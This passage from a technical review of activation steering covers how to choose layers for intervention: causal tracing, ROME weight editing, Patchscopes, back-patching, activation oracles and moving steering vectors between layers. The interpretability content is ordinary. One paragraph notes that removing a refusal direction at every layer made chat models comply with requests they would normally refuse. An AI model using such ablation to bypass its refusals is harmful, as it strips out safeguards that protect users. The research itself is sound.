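Nelwan and Wicaksono report that the predictor recovers 93% of the oracle's gain in Llama and 65% in Aya. Those figures count the whole improvement over no steering, much of which fixed layers can also provide. In Llama, the predictor recovers about three quarters of the oracle's advantage over fixed layers chosen using the test answers, but in Aya it recovers almost none. This is a hard comparison because nobody could choose those fixed layers in practice. An ordinary labelled sweep would be a fairer baseline, but the usable alternatives they tested were LayerNavigator and steering all 32 layers. The Aya averages are also uncertain,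 since each trait had only 8 to 32 questions.

They also found that each question's best set of layers always did better than the best set for another question with the same intended answer. If both sets were scored on the first question, this result was guaranteed, because that question's own set was chosen as the best of all possible sets.

Part of the variation between questions may come from whether the intended answer is "Yes" or "No". In Llama, the fixed layers that raised the probability of "Yes" when it was the intended answer often lowered the probability of "No" when that was the intended answer. A predictor could therefore do well by learning which questions have "Yes" as the intended answer and choosing layers where the vector makes that word more likely. Testing two fixed sets of layers, one for each answer, would help show whether every question needs its own set.

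Nguyen and colleagues tested the same predictor on their five models. The average probability of the intended answer was 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for the main version of TopoSteer. The full evaluation took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4, so avoiding steered runs saves little time when labelled examples are available. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the vectors one layer at a time. After each addition, they extracted new vectors and chose the next layer again. With TopoSteer's main score, this did slightly worse than steering all the layers together in 8 of 10 comparisons.

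Steering at too many layers can make a model's writing incoherent. Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the steered models to explain their answers and counted a severe failure when the explanation's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, rose by more than 100. Of 942 such failures, 915 came from steering Llama towards wanting to create allies without reducing the strength per layer. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. Adding layers one at a time and stopping when another layer no longer helped avoided nearly all the failures. The norm (length) of the final hidden state stayed about the same during these failures, so checking it would not have revealed them.

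## Patching and editing activations at a chosen depth

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, whereas steering usually adds the same vector whatever the prompt. Researchers can therefore use patching to test how much one layer and one token position contribute to a particular answer. They have used the results to decide where to edit a model's weights. They have also inserted hidden states at layers other than the ones they came from.

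### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a version of patching called causal tracing. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completes with "Seattle". The method uses three kinds of run:

1. Clean run: run the prompt and save the hidden state at every layer and position.
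2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and run the prompt again. "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Restored run: repeat the corrupted run, but put back one saved hidden state, such as the one at layer 15 on the last subject token, and let the later layers continue from there. Do this for every layer and position in turn.

The effect of a hidden state is the probability it brings back:

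effect = P("Seattle", corrupted with one state restored) − P("Seattle", corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Restoring a state that raised it to 0.462 would recover half the loss.

Meng and colleagues mapped the effects by layer and token position, averaging over 1,000 facts. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single hidden state had strong effects in two regions. One was the last token in the last layers, where a strong effect was inevitable because the model computes its prediction from the final hidden state at that position. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points, nearly half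 the loss.

A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a strong effect at layer 15 doesn't mean that layer 15 retrieved the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. They also restored hidden states while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. This removed the effect of restoring states from the lowest layers but made little difference for states from higher layers. Early states therefore seem to affect the prediction through the middle MLPs.

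It is easy to read too much into these maps. Researchers usually restore MLP outputs in several neighbouring layers at once (Hase and colleagues use five by default), so the layer responsible may be a few layers away from the peak. A weak effect at the subject's token in late layers doesn't mean the information is gone, because attention may already have copied it to the last token. Restoring a state tests only whether it is enough to bring back the answer. Copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary, though later layers may partly repair the damage.

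### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLPs store facts. When the hidden state identifies a subject, these MLPs add what the model has learned about it. To test this, they edited the weights. Each MLP ends with a matrix W, which turns a vector k of neuron activations into the MLP's output. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk is the value. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

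1. Choose a layer and average k at the last subject token over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject. Call the result k\*.
2. Search for an MLP output v\* that makes "Paris" likely while barely changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the key k\* produces v\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*.

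On 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before. When Meng and colleagues tried different layers, edits at layer 18, within the region they had identified by tracing, carried over best to new wordings. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

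MEMIT, a later method for editing many facts at once, spreads its changes over several layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default, and both methods can change facts by editing within layers 4 to 9.

### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested whether the match between tracing and editing, which had been shown for averages across facts, also holds for single facts. If it does, facts that tracing places at different layers, such as 5 and 17, should each be easiest to edit at their own layer. The researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, many of which had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, for example at layers 16 to 20. They edited every fact at nine different layers and measured how far each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

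At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others, which left tracing very little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also ran four editing methods, including MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning, on five tasks, such as inserting, erasing and strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

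The clearest link appeared in a task set up like tracing, where the edit has to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing may therefore partly reflect how the model handles noisy input.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may arise because many layers could store any given fact, but only some of them happen to. All the MLPs add to the same running sum, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what five or ten other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether tracing helps to choose a layer than about how models store facts.

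The way ROME finds v\* could also hide differences between layers. The search runs separately for each chosen layer and uses the model's output as its target, so it can find a vector that works with the layers above. This may also be why the reasoning vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* worked about equally well at different layers.

Hase and colleagues also point out that finding where a run carries a fact is a different problem from finding the best place to change it. Gilg and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma between the best layers for patching and the best layers for steering, but they patched and steered at different tokens, so their experiments don't directly test Hase and colleagues' claim.

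Tracing did help choose the token to edit, since ROME works better on the last subject token than on others. The evidence against using it to choose the layer comes from GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on short English prompts, and Hase and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. For a new model, trying edits at several layers and measuring the results is safer than relying on a tracing map.

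### Changing one run or changing the weights

Patching and steering change hidden states during a run and leave the model itself as it was. A weight edit affects every later run. For any key k, ROME changes the MLP's output by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is a fixed vector, and the rest is a number that equals 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for unrelated ones. A ROME edit therefore works like a steering vector that takes effect whenever the subject comes up. As with steering, the later layers have to respond to the added vector in the intended way. The key also has to identify the subject, which may rule out very early layers.

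In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had the 40-layer model Vicuna 13B describe its own hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described Wales for layers 1 to 3 and the title of princess for layers 4 and 5. It did not describe Diana until layer 6. A ROME edit about Diana at layer 2 might therefore use a key that mostly represents Wales, and change the wrong facts.

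The best layer for changing activations during a run may not be the best layer for editing weights. Tracing maps and steering sweeps show the effects of changing activations, while ROME's results by layer show the effects of editing MLP weights. ROME's use of layer 6 in GPT-J is therefore no reason to steer at that layer. Weight edits also need to be tested on other subjects, because the change stays in the model.

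### Inserting a hidden state at another layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a method called a Patchscope to have a model describe a hidden state in words. They saved the hidden state from a run on one prompt (the source), then ran the model on a second prompt (the target), which listed examples such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ended with the placeholder "x". At a chosen layer of the second run, they replaced the hidden state of "x" with the saved one and let the model write a description. The source and target layers can differ, and if the target is the last layer, the method reduces to the logit lens.

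The descriptions of Diana used the same layer for source and target. In another experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every combination of source and target layers in GPT-J. For example, they inserted the hidden state of "States", from a text about the United States, into "The largest city in x". The model gave the right answer most often when both layers were in the early to middle range. Late source layers worked less well, perhaps because their hidden states have shifted towards predicting the next token.

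Late target layers also did worse, partly because the layers below the target have already processed "x", and later tokens can still attend to those hidden states. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the state for "Paris Hilton" at layer 10 of Vicuna, the model wrote "x is a placeholder". A failure at a late target layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer couldn't use the inserted state.

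Patchscopes can correct a model's answers to two-step questions, such as who is "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The method runs the part about the company separately, takes the hidden state at its end, where the model may already represent Microsoft, and inserts it at the end of "The current CEO of". With this patch, Vicuna 13B answered 50% of 46 questions correctly, compared with 20% without it. For most source layers, inserting the state at layers 6 to 16 worked best. On average, inserting a state at its own layer or an earlier one worked better than inserting it at a later one.

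The 50% figure is a best case because a question counted as solved if any of the 1,600 combinations of source and target layer produced the answer, while the unpatched model had one attempt. Asking the model to think step by step gave 36%, but replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

### Back-patching

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler repair called back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back at an earlier layer, at the same position in the same prompt, so that the layers in between processed it a second time.

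Biran and colleagues also used two-step questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must get from "Imagine" to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They selected questions where the model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. The table shows the share of these failures that back-patching corrected when applied either at the end of the first step ("Imagine") or at the last token of the prompt ("is").

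| Model | Layers | End of first step | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63% | 62% |

In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the end of the first step mostly came from lower layers, and none went into the highest layers. At the last token, patches worked best when taken from upper layers and inserted into lower ones.

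These figures also count a question as repaired if any pair of layers works, so the success rate for a fixed pair must be lower. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source comes after the target. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of failures would count as repaired. Real pairs aren't independent, and most accidental changes wouldn't produce the right name, but a control using hidden states from unrelated prompts would show how many repairs come from simply trying many pairs. The 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs, which gives it more chances for an accidental repair.

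Biran and colleagues report that, with back-patching, the model still got 100% of the questions it had already answered correctly. But a question counts as correct if any one pair of source and target layers gives the right answer, so back-patching with other pairs could still do harm. The paper doesn't present back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

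Biran and colleagues' explanation is that the model finishes the first step too late. Early layers can look up facts about Lennon, but if the model identifies him only after those layers, the later ones may lack the fact about his spouse. Back-patching gives the early layers another chance to look it up. The timing evidence is mixed. Using a Patchscope, they found that intermediate answers such as Lennon first became readable in LLaMA 3 8B at layer 8.9 on average when the model got the question right, and at layer 11.9 when it got it wrong. But in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

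*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead attributes the problem to weak recall in the early layers. Inserting a deeper hidden state there makes the model more likely to recall entities connected with the second step, including the answer. Both accounts predict that moving late states to early layers helps, so the repair rates can't be used to choose between them. Gurnee and colleagues' word swaps in Claude fit the first account better, but Nanda's check on an open model found no clear evidence of intermediate steps.

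Whichever account is right, successful back-patches suggest that early layers can use some later hidden states without conversion. The length of the patched state's vector may limit how well this works. If it is five times as long as the states that normally occur at the target layer, each layer can still process it because of normalisation, but the layer's output is only a fifth of its usual size relative to the state it is added to. Rescaling the patched state to the usual length at the target layer would test whether this matters.

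### When the receiving model is trained

Patchscopes and back-patching leave the receiving model's weights unchanged. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer questions about hidden states. The question might be "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by the source layer's number and a "?" as a placeholder for each hidden state. After the copy's second layer, they add the saved state v to the placeholder's hidden state h, scaled to the same length:

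h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The training data contained about a million examples, with states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth. Some examples contained questions about the system prompt or the type of text, and others required predicting the words before or after the saved states. The resulting activation oracles could recover information that never appeared in the prompt. When Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without using it, an oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

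This is weaker evidence than a successful Patchscope that layer 2 and the middle layers share a format, because the oracle was trained to read the inserted states. If someone applied the same random rotation to every saved state before inserting it, a model without this training would almost certainly fail, because the information would no longer lie along the directions its layers use. An oracle trained on rotated states could probably learn to undo the rotation. Since the prompt includes the source layer's number, an oracle could also learn a separate conversion for each layer. Its success, like a probe's, shows that the state contains the information, but not that the original model's layer 2 could have used it.

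A comparison with untrained models doesn't show whether the states' original format helps an oracle read them, either. The untrained models scored near chance on seven classification tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues think this is probably because such models are sensitive to prompt formatting. Training teaches an oracle both to read the inserted states and to answer this kind of question. Training one oracle on normal states and another on rotated ones would help to separate these two effects. If the original format helps, the oracle trained on normal states should learn faster or perform better.

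The best layers for an oracle also depend on the trained system. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on different source layers. Layer 22, at 62% of the depth, was the best single layer, and using layers 21 to 25 together worked better still. Like a probe sweep, this comparison measures how much a trained oracle can extract at each depth.

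The layer where the state is inserted also matters. Karvonen and colleagues improved performance on one test by 11% by inserting states after the second layer instead of the first. Bauer and colleagues found that replacing the placeholder's embedding with the state worked much worse than adding the state after the second layer. They suggest that directions change sharply around the first layer and less afterwards, so a state from a middle layer fits better after the first layers. If so, the state's original format would still matter even when the receiver is trained. But Bauer and colleagues haven't tested this explanation, and their two methods also differ in how they scale the state and whether they add it to the existing activation or replace that activation with it.

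An oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the hidden state and answering from that text. This is called text inversion. Because of it, a correct answer doesn't show that the model had computed the answer at the source layer. Oracles also invent details. On a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left just 19.4% of the cases.

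## Using a direction unchanged at another layer

A steering vector, like a hidden state in back-patching, can be used at a layer other than the one it came from. For example, a good vector from layer 13 becomes a transferred vector when someone adds it at layer 10 or 20. The simplest approach is to add it unchanged.

### A layer-13 vector at other layers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested this on chat versions of Llama 2 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which introduced the CAA recipe. They studied seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. They built each vector from the hidden states at the answer letter ("A" or "B") in two-choice questions, and added it at every position after the user's prompt.

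Panickssery and colleagues first compared native vectors from different layers. Vectors from nearby layers were more similar than vectors from distant ones, and the similarity fell more slowly with distance in the second half of the model. The researchers suggest that a concept's representation settles once the model has extracted the concept.

Panickssery and colleagues then added the layer-13 vectors at earlier and later layers. The vectors still steered the model, and at some earlier layers the effect was larger than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers conclude that the direction represents the behaviour generally and is not specific to one layer. They suggest that the effect drops because the model has already used the relevant information by then.

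The larger effect at earlier layers may only reflect stronger steering. The test used the same vector length at every layer, but hidden states get longer with depth. If they got 5% longer at each layer, the vector's strength relative to the hidden state would be about 48% higher at layer 5 than at layer 13, and about 18% lower at layer 17 than at layer 13. Panickssery and colleagues give a similar warning about their search for the best native layer. Such gradual growth would not by itself explain a steep drop, though.

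The drop may also be due more to the layer than to the vector. In the 7B model, native vectors worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours, so a late layer may be a poor place to apply any vector. Suppose the layer-13 vector changes a behaviour score by 0.05 at layer 20, and the native layer-20 vector changes it by 0.06. The transferred vector then does nearly as well as the native one, although both effects are small.

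### A layer-50 direction at layer 33

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, moved directions much further. They steered models towards irrelevant topics to test whether the models would detect this and return to the question. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, they took directions from an SAE trained on layer 50 and added them at layer 33.

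At least some of these directions kept their meaning. One, labelled as representing body positions, made the model answer a question about probability by describing standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The match between the label and the answer is better evidence of transfer than the drop in answer quality. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength of each direction until the model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100, and a strong enough random vector might also lower the score that far.

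McKenzie and colleagues report that steering at layer 33 gave higher-quality results and more interpretable self-correction than steering at layer 50. They suggest that intervening earlier leaves more layers to process the disturbance and possibly correct it. The better results therefore don't mean that the directions steered more strongly at layer 33, and someone who wants the steering to last might prefer a layer that leads to less correction. The researchers acknowledge that they chose layer 33 after seeing favourable outcomes, which could bias the results, though they chose it before their main ablation experiments.

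They also steered with native vectors, made from layer-33 hidden states for the titles of random Wikipedia articles. The model restarted its answer and improved it in 3.6% of 278 responses, compared with 3.8% for the SAE directions. The transferred directions therefore don't seem to be the reason for the self-correction. But the 95% confidence interval for the native vectors is 2.0% to 6.5%, and the two kinds of vector differ in more than the layer they came from.

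Researchers have also taken a single refusal direction from one layer of a chat model and removed it at every layer. Models changed this way complied with many requests they would normally refuse. Removing the direction at a few layers may account for most of the effect, so this result doesn't show that the direction would work at each layer on its own.

Intervening at every layer can also have a much stronger effect than intervening at one. In the preprint *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt that asks for a personality trait. They set the steering strength so that answers were as coherent as those produced by the prompt. Depending on the model, average trait scores were then 49 to 57 when they steered one layer and 84 to 96 when they steered all layers. Each layer had its own vector, so the experiment didn't test how well a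 single direction would work at all of them.

### Do vectors from different layers do the same thing?

Two vectors can produce similar scores in different ways. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* allows a closer comparison because it trained a reasoning vector at every layer of two models. Each training run started with a zero vector at one layer and changed only that vector, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests, with layers numbered from 0. In every row except the second, the model sampled each token according to its probabilities.

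| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| No vector, always choosing the most likely token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| One vector at any other layer | 35.1–40.1%, except about 21% at layers 23 and 24 | 20.1–24.7% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

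The similar scores across layers are less striking in Llama than they look, because always choosing the most likely token gives 21.5% without any vector, and many of the trained vectors do little better. A vector could produce much of this gain just by making the model more confident in its first choice, which may be possible from almost any layer. In Qwen, most of the vectors clearly do more than that.

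The two weak layers in Qwen show that neighbouring layers can differ greatly. The study traced the problem to the normalisation at the input of layer 25, which limits the effect of vectors added just before it. A vector trained at the point just after this normalisation recovered most of the lost performance. Moving a vector by a single layer can therefore make it much less effective, even if the concept's direction hasn't changed.

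The shift that an early vector causes at later layers soon stops resembling the vectors trained there. For the layer-14 vector in Qwen, the cosine similarity between the shift and the trained vector was 0.53 at layer 15, 0.23 at layer 17 and 0.10 at layer 21. In Llama, it was only 0.29 at layer 15. These values are above chance (about 0.02) but low for vectors that produce similar scores. Some of the difference may come from training, since two runs at the same layer might also produce different vectors.

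Vectors at right angles can still have the same effect, so the study trained additional vectors at layers 14 and 15, each at right angles to the others at its layer. Accuracy fell with each additional vector. The study concludes that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. But this experiment compares directions only within a layer. A vector added at an earlier layer goes through additional processing, which may make its effect similar to that of a vector added at a later layer.

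The final hidden states suggest that this happens to some extent. For each vector, the study averaged the shift it caused in Qwen's final hidden state. These shifts fell into three groups:

- Vectors at layers 0 to 17 caused similar shifts.
- Vectors at layers 18 to 26 formed a second group. Its shifts still resembled those of the first, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between any two shifts from layers 0 to 26.
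- The vector at the last layer, layer 27, caused a very different shift, with a cosine of about 0.21 with the others.

Most of the vectors therefore pushed the final hidden state in similar directions, although the vectors were very different. The model itself may cause part of this similarity. Fernando and Guitchounts measured Jacobians and found that unrelated small changes in early layers ended up mostly in the same few directions at the output. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much similarity to expect from untrained vectors.

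The last-layer vector works in a much simpler way. It can improve reasoning scores just by changing how answers begin. In Qwen, its largest effect is on the first token of the answer, and the token it promotes most is "To" (the cosine between the vector and that token's unembedding row is 0.37). Removing the vector and adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the vector mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the answer, and adding that word to the prompt also helped.

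The researchers also took the vector trained at the second-to-last layer and added it, unchanged, after the last layer. In both models, accuracy fell to roughly the level of the vector trained at the last layer. Judging by the scores for those two vectors, the gain would shrink from about 23 points to 15 in Qwen and from about 8 to 3 in Llama. The vector could still affect the output directly, but the last layer no longer processed it. Much of the loss seems to come from bypassing the last layer's MLP, because in Llama the vector kept about 70% of its gain when the researchers added it after attention but before the MLP.

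### Three reasons why an unchanged vector can work

Suppose a vector v from layer 13 also steers the model when added at another layer. This has at least three possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same vector.

**Shared directions.** The model may represent the behaviour along nearly the same direction at both layers. A layer that normally responds to this direction would then respond to v in the same way. If so, v should transfer well to an earlier or later layer whose native vector is similar, and its effect should weaken as the native vectors become less alike.

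If someone adds v at layer 8, the skip connections carry it to layer 13, where the later layers can use it as usual, even if the direction means nothing at layer 8. In the toy model, "plural" lies along (1, 0) before layer 11 and along (0, 1) after it. Although these directions are at right angles, adding (0, 1) before layer 11 works as long as layer 11 doesn't respond to it, because the vector arrives unchanged. Adding (1, 0) after layer 11 fails, because the vector stays (1, 0) and the later layers read "plural" along (0, 1).

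The added vector v may line up with the unembedding rows of certain tokens and raise their scores directly, without any processing by later layers. For example, a refusal vector might simply make "Sorry" more likely. Skip connections carry the same v to the final hidden state from any layer, so this direct effect should be about the same at every layer, including the last.

| Explanation | If v moves to an earlier layer | If v moves to a later layer |
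|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | works where the native vectors are similar | works where the native vectors are similar and later layers still use the direction |
| Skip connection | works even where the native vectors differ, unless the layers in between cancel v or respond to it in an unwanted way | fails once v is past the layers that use it |
| Direct push on the output | has about the same effect | has about the same effect, even at the last layer |

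These predictions assume that v keeps the same length. If someone rescales v to keep its relative strength constant, v becomes longer at later layers, and its direct effect on the output also increases.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

A direct push can't explain much of the Llama 2 result. Panickssery and colleagues scored the model by the probability of the answer letter that matched the behaviour, which was "A" for some questions and "B" for others. A vector that always makes "A" more likely would raise the score on the first kind of question and lower it on the second. To raise the score on both kinds of question, the vector has to affect layers that connect the content of each answer with its letter.

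This may also explain the steep drop around layer 17. If the answer letter is mostly determined by then, adding the vector later can do little to change it. In that case, the drop could depend on the multiple-choice format. An open-ended answer involves many more choices, so adding the vector at a layer too late to change a letter may still change the wording or tone.

The direct push does explain the effect of the last-layer vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, which promote particular opening words. So how a vector transfers can depend on what it does. Before moving a vector to a late layer, it helps to multiply it by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes.

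Shared directions alone don't explain the Llama 2 results well either. The layer-13 vector lost most of its effect not far beyond layer 13, even though the similarity between native vectors fell more slowly in the second half of the model. That slower fall should make transfer between those layers easier. The loss could happen if the direction persists but fewer of the remaining layers use it. Similar native vectors are therefore weak evidence that a vector will still work at a later layer.

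The skip connection fits the general pattern best, because the layer-13 vector worked at earlier layers and lost its effect at later ones. The successful move from layer 50 to layer 33 was also to an earlier layer. But differences in relative strength would also favour earlier layers, and shared directions could explain both successes if the native vectors at those layers are similar.

Steering from a layer where the model doesn't yet represent the behaviour would be more informative. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the hidden states for their refusal examples along the two directions of greatest variance. In Llama 2 7B, the examples separated clearly by behaviour at layer 10 but not at layer 9. If a layer-13 refusal vector v steered the model from layer 5, that would suggest the skip connection carries v forward, because a shared direction for refusal probably doesn't exist at layer 5.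 Subtracting v at layer 13 should then remove most of the effect, whereas much of it should remain if layers 6 to 13 had already responded to v.

The skip connection should also make probes and steering vectors transfer better in opposite directions. It only carries components forward, so a probe should transfer better to a deeper layer, as the jailbreak probes in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* did. A steering vector has to reach the layers that use it, so it should transfer better to an earlier layer. Even if a probe transfers well in one direction, a steering vector may not.

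Later layers can also reshape the effect of a poorly matched steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the changes caused by steering with those caused by a prompt that asks for the same trait. Steering Llama 3.2 3B towards sycophancy at layer 16 moved the hidden states at that layer further from the prompted ones, but moved those in later layers closer. The prompt affected some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. The steering vector changed all tokens equally at layer 16, but by layer 26 its effects had begun to follow the prompt's pattern.

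An earlier layer gives the model more opportunity for this kind of reshaping, which may help a transferred vector work. But the extra layers may also weaken the intended effect, as McKenzie and colleagues' explanation for the self-correction suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, early layers also change small vectors much more than late layers do, so a vector moved back many layers to an early one is more likely to be distorted.

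On this evidence, moving a vector a few layers earlier is a safer first attempt than moving it later, provided its length is adjusted to the hidden states at the new layer. Either move may fail, and converting the vector or computing a new one at that layer may work better.

These transfer tests used only models with a single residual stream, including Llama 2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Some newer designs use hyper-connections, which keep several residual streams in parallel and mix them between layers with learned weights. Adding a vector to such a model involves choosing a stream as well as a layer. Mixing may then shrink the vector or spread it across streams before it reaches the layers that use it, so the prediction that a vector arrives unchanged through the skip connection may not hold.

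## Converting a direction for another layer

A direction that doesn't work at another layer in its original form may work there after conversion. The layer-to-layer Jacobian J describes how a small change at layer l affects a later layer m, so it gives the rules for converting directions between the two. Steering vectors and probes need different rules because steering adds a vector to the hidden state, while a probe multiplies the hidden state by its weights.

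### Four conversions

To first order, adding a vector v at layer l changes the hidden state at layer m by Jv, where J is the Jacobian of layer m's hidden state with respect to layer l's. Adding Jv directly at layer m therefore has approximately the same effect.

A probe at layer m with weight vector w computes the score w·h(m). Adding a small vector u at layer l changes that score by

w·(Ju) = (Jᵀw)·u

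So a probe at layer l with weights Jᵀw responds to u just as the original probe responds at the later layer. The J-lens uses this rule with a row of the unembedding matrix as w. Converting a probe v from layer l to the later layer requires solving Jᵀw = v for w instead of multiplying by Jᵀ.

| | From layer l to a later layer m | From layer m to an earlier layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector v | add Jv | add u, where Ju = v |
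| Probe weights w | use z, where Jᵀz = w | use Jᵀw |

For example, in two dimensions, J = [[1, 1], [0, 0.5]] maps (a, b) at layer l to (a + b, 0.5b) at layer m. The steering vector (0, 1) becomes (1, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with (0, 1).

A probe with weights (1, 0) at layer m reads the first coordinate, which is a + b in layer l's coordinates, so its weights at layer l should be (1, 1). But a steering vector of (1, 0) at layer m converts to (1, 0) at layer l, because that is the only vector at layer l that becomes (1, 0) at layer m. The same direction at layer m therefore has two counterparts at layer l, 45 degrees apart.

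Adding the probe's version at layer l steers the model but has a side effect. Scaled to length 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0.35) at the later layer. It raises the first coordinate more than any other vector of that length, but it also changes the second. The vector (1, 0) raises the first coordinate by only 1 but leaves the second unchanged.

If J were a pure rotation, both rules would give the same answer, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. Real Jacobians also stretch and shrink directions, so the two rules can give different answers. People use difference-in-means directions both as probes and as steering vectors, and the right conversion depends on which use is intended.

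A converted probe also needs a new constant. If h̄ is the mean hidden state at a layer, the constant b becomes

b′ = b + w·(h̄(m) − J h̄(l))

All these rules account for a vector's effect at only a single token position. Attention carries part of an early vector's effect to later positions, so adding Jv at layer m at the same position omits that part. If the vector is added at every position, the change at each position is the sum of the effects from that position and all earlier ones.

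### Why moving a steering vector back is unstable

In the example, getting (0, 1) at layer m requires adding (−2, 2) at layer l, which is 2.8 times as long. J halves the second coordinate, so it must start as 2 to become 1, and the −2 cancels the 2's effect on the first coordinate. If J had 0.01 in place of 0.5, the added vector would have to be (−100, 100), about 141 times as long as (0, 1).

J describes only the effects of small changes, so a vector that long probably won't arrive as predicted. Its length also magnifies small errors in J. If the top-right entry were really 1.01 instead of 1, the added vector would arrive as (1, 1), with an unwanted part as large as the intended one.

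The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalises long vectors. It minimises ‖Ju − v‖² + λ‖u‖², and the solution is

u = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀv

In an output direction where J has singular value σ, ridge regression produces a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of the intended change. With λ = 0.01, that is 99% for σ = 1, 50% for σ = 0.1 and 1% for σ = 0.01. Ridge regression therefore reproduces little of v in the output directions where J has the smallest singular values. As λ grows, the direction of u approaches that of Jᵀv, so a strong penalty converts the steering vector as if it were a probe.

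The problem gets worse the farther apart the layers are. In Llama 3.1 8B, small changes in the early layers affect the late layers mostly along the same few directions, so they cannproduce most of the vectors one might want there.

### Four ways to estimate the map

| Map | Data and cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on paired hidden states | thousands to millions of tokens, forward passes only | mistakes correlation for effect, and can miss concepts with little variance |
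| Best-fitting rotation | paired vectors and one singular value decomposition | can't stretch or shrink individual directions |
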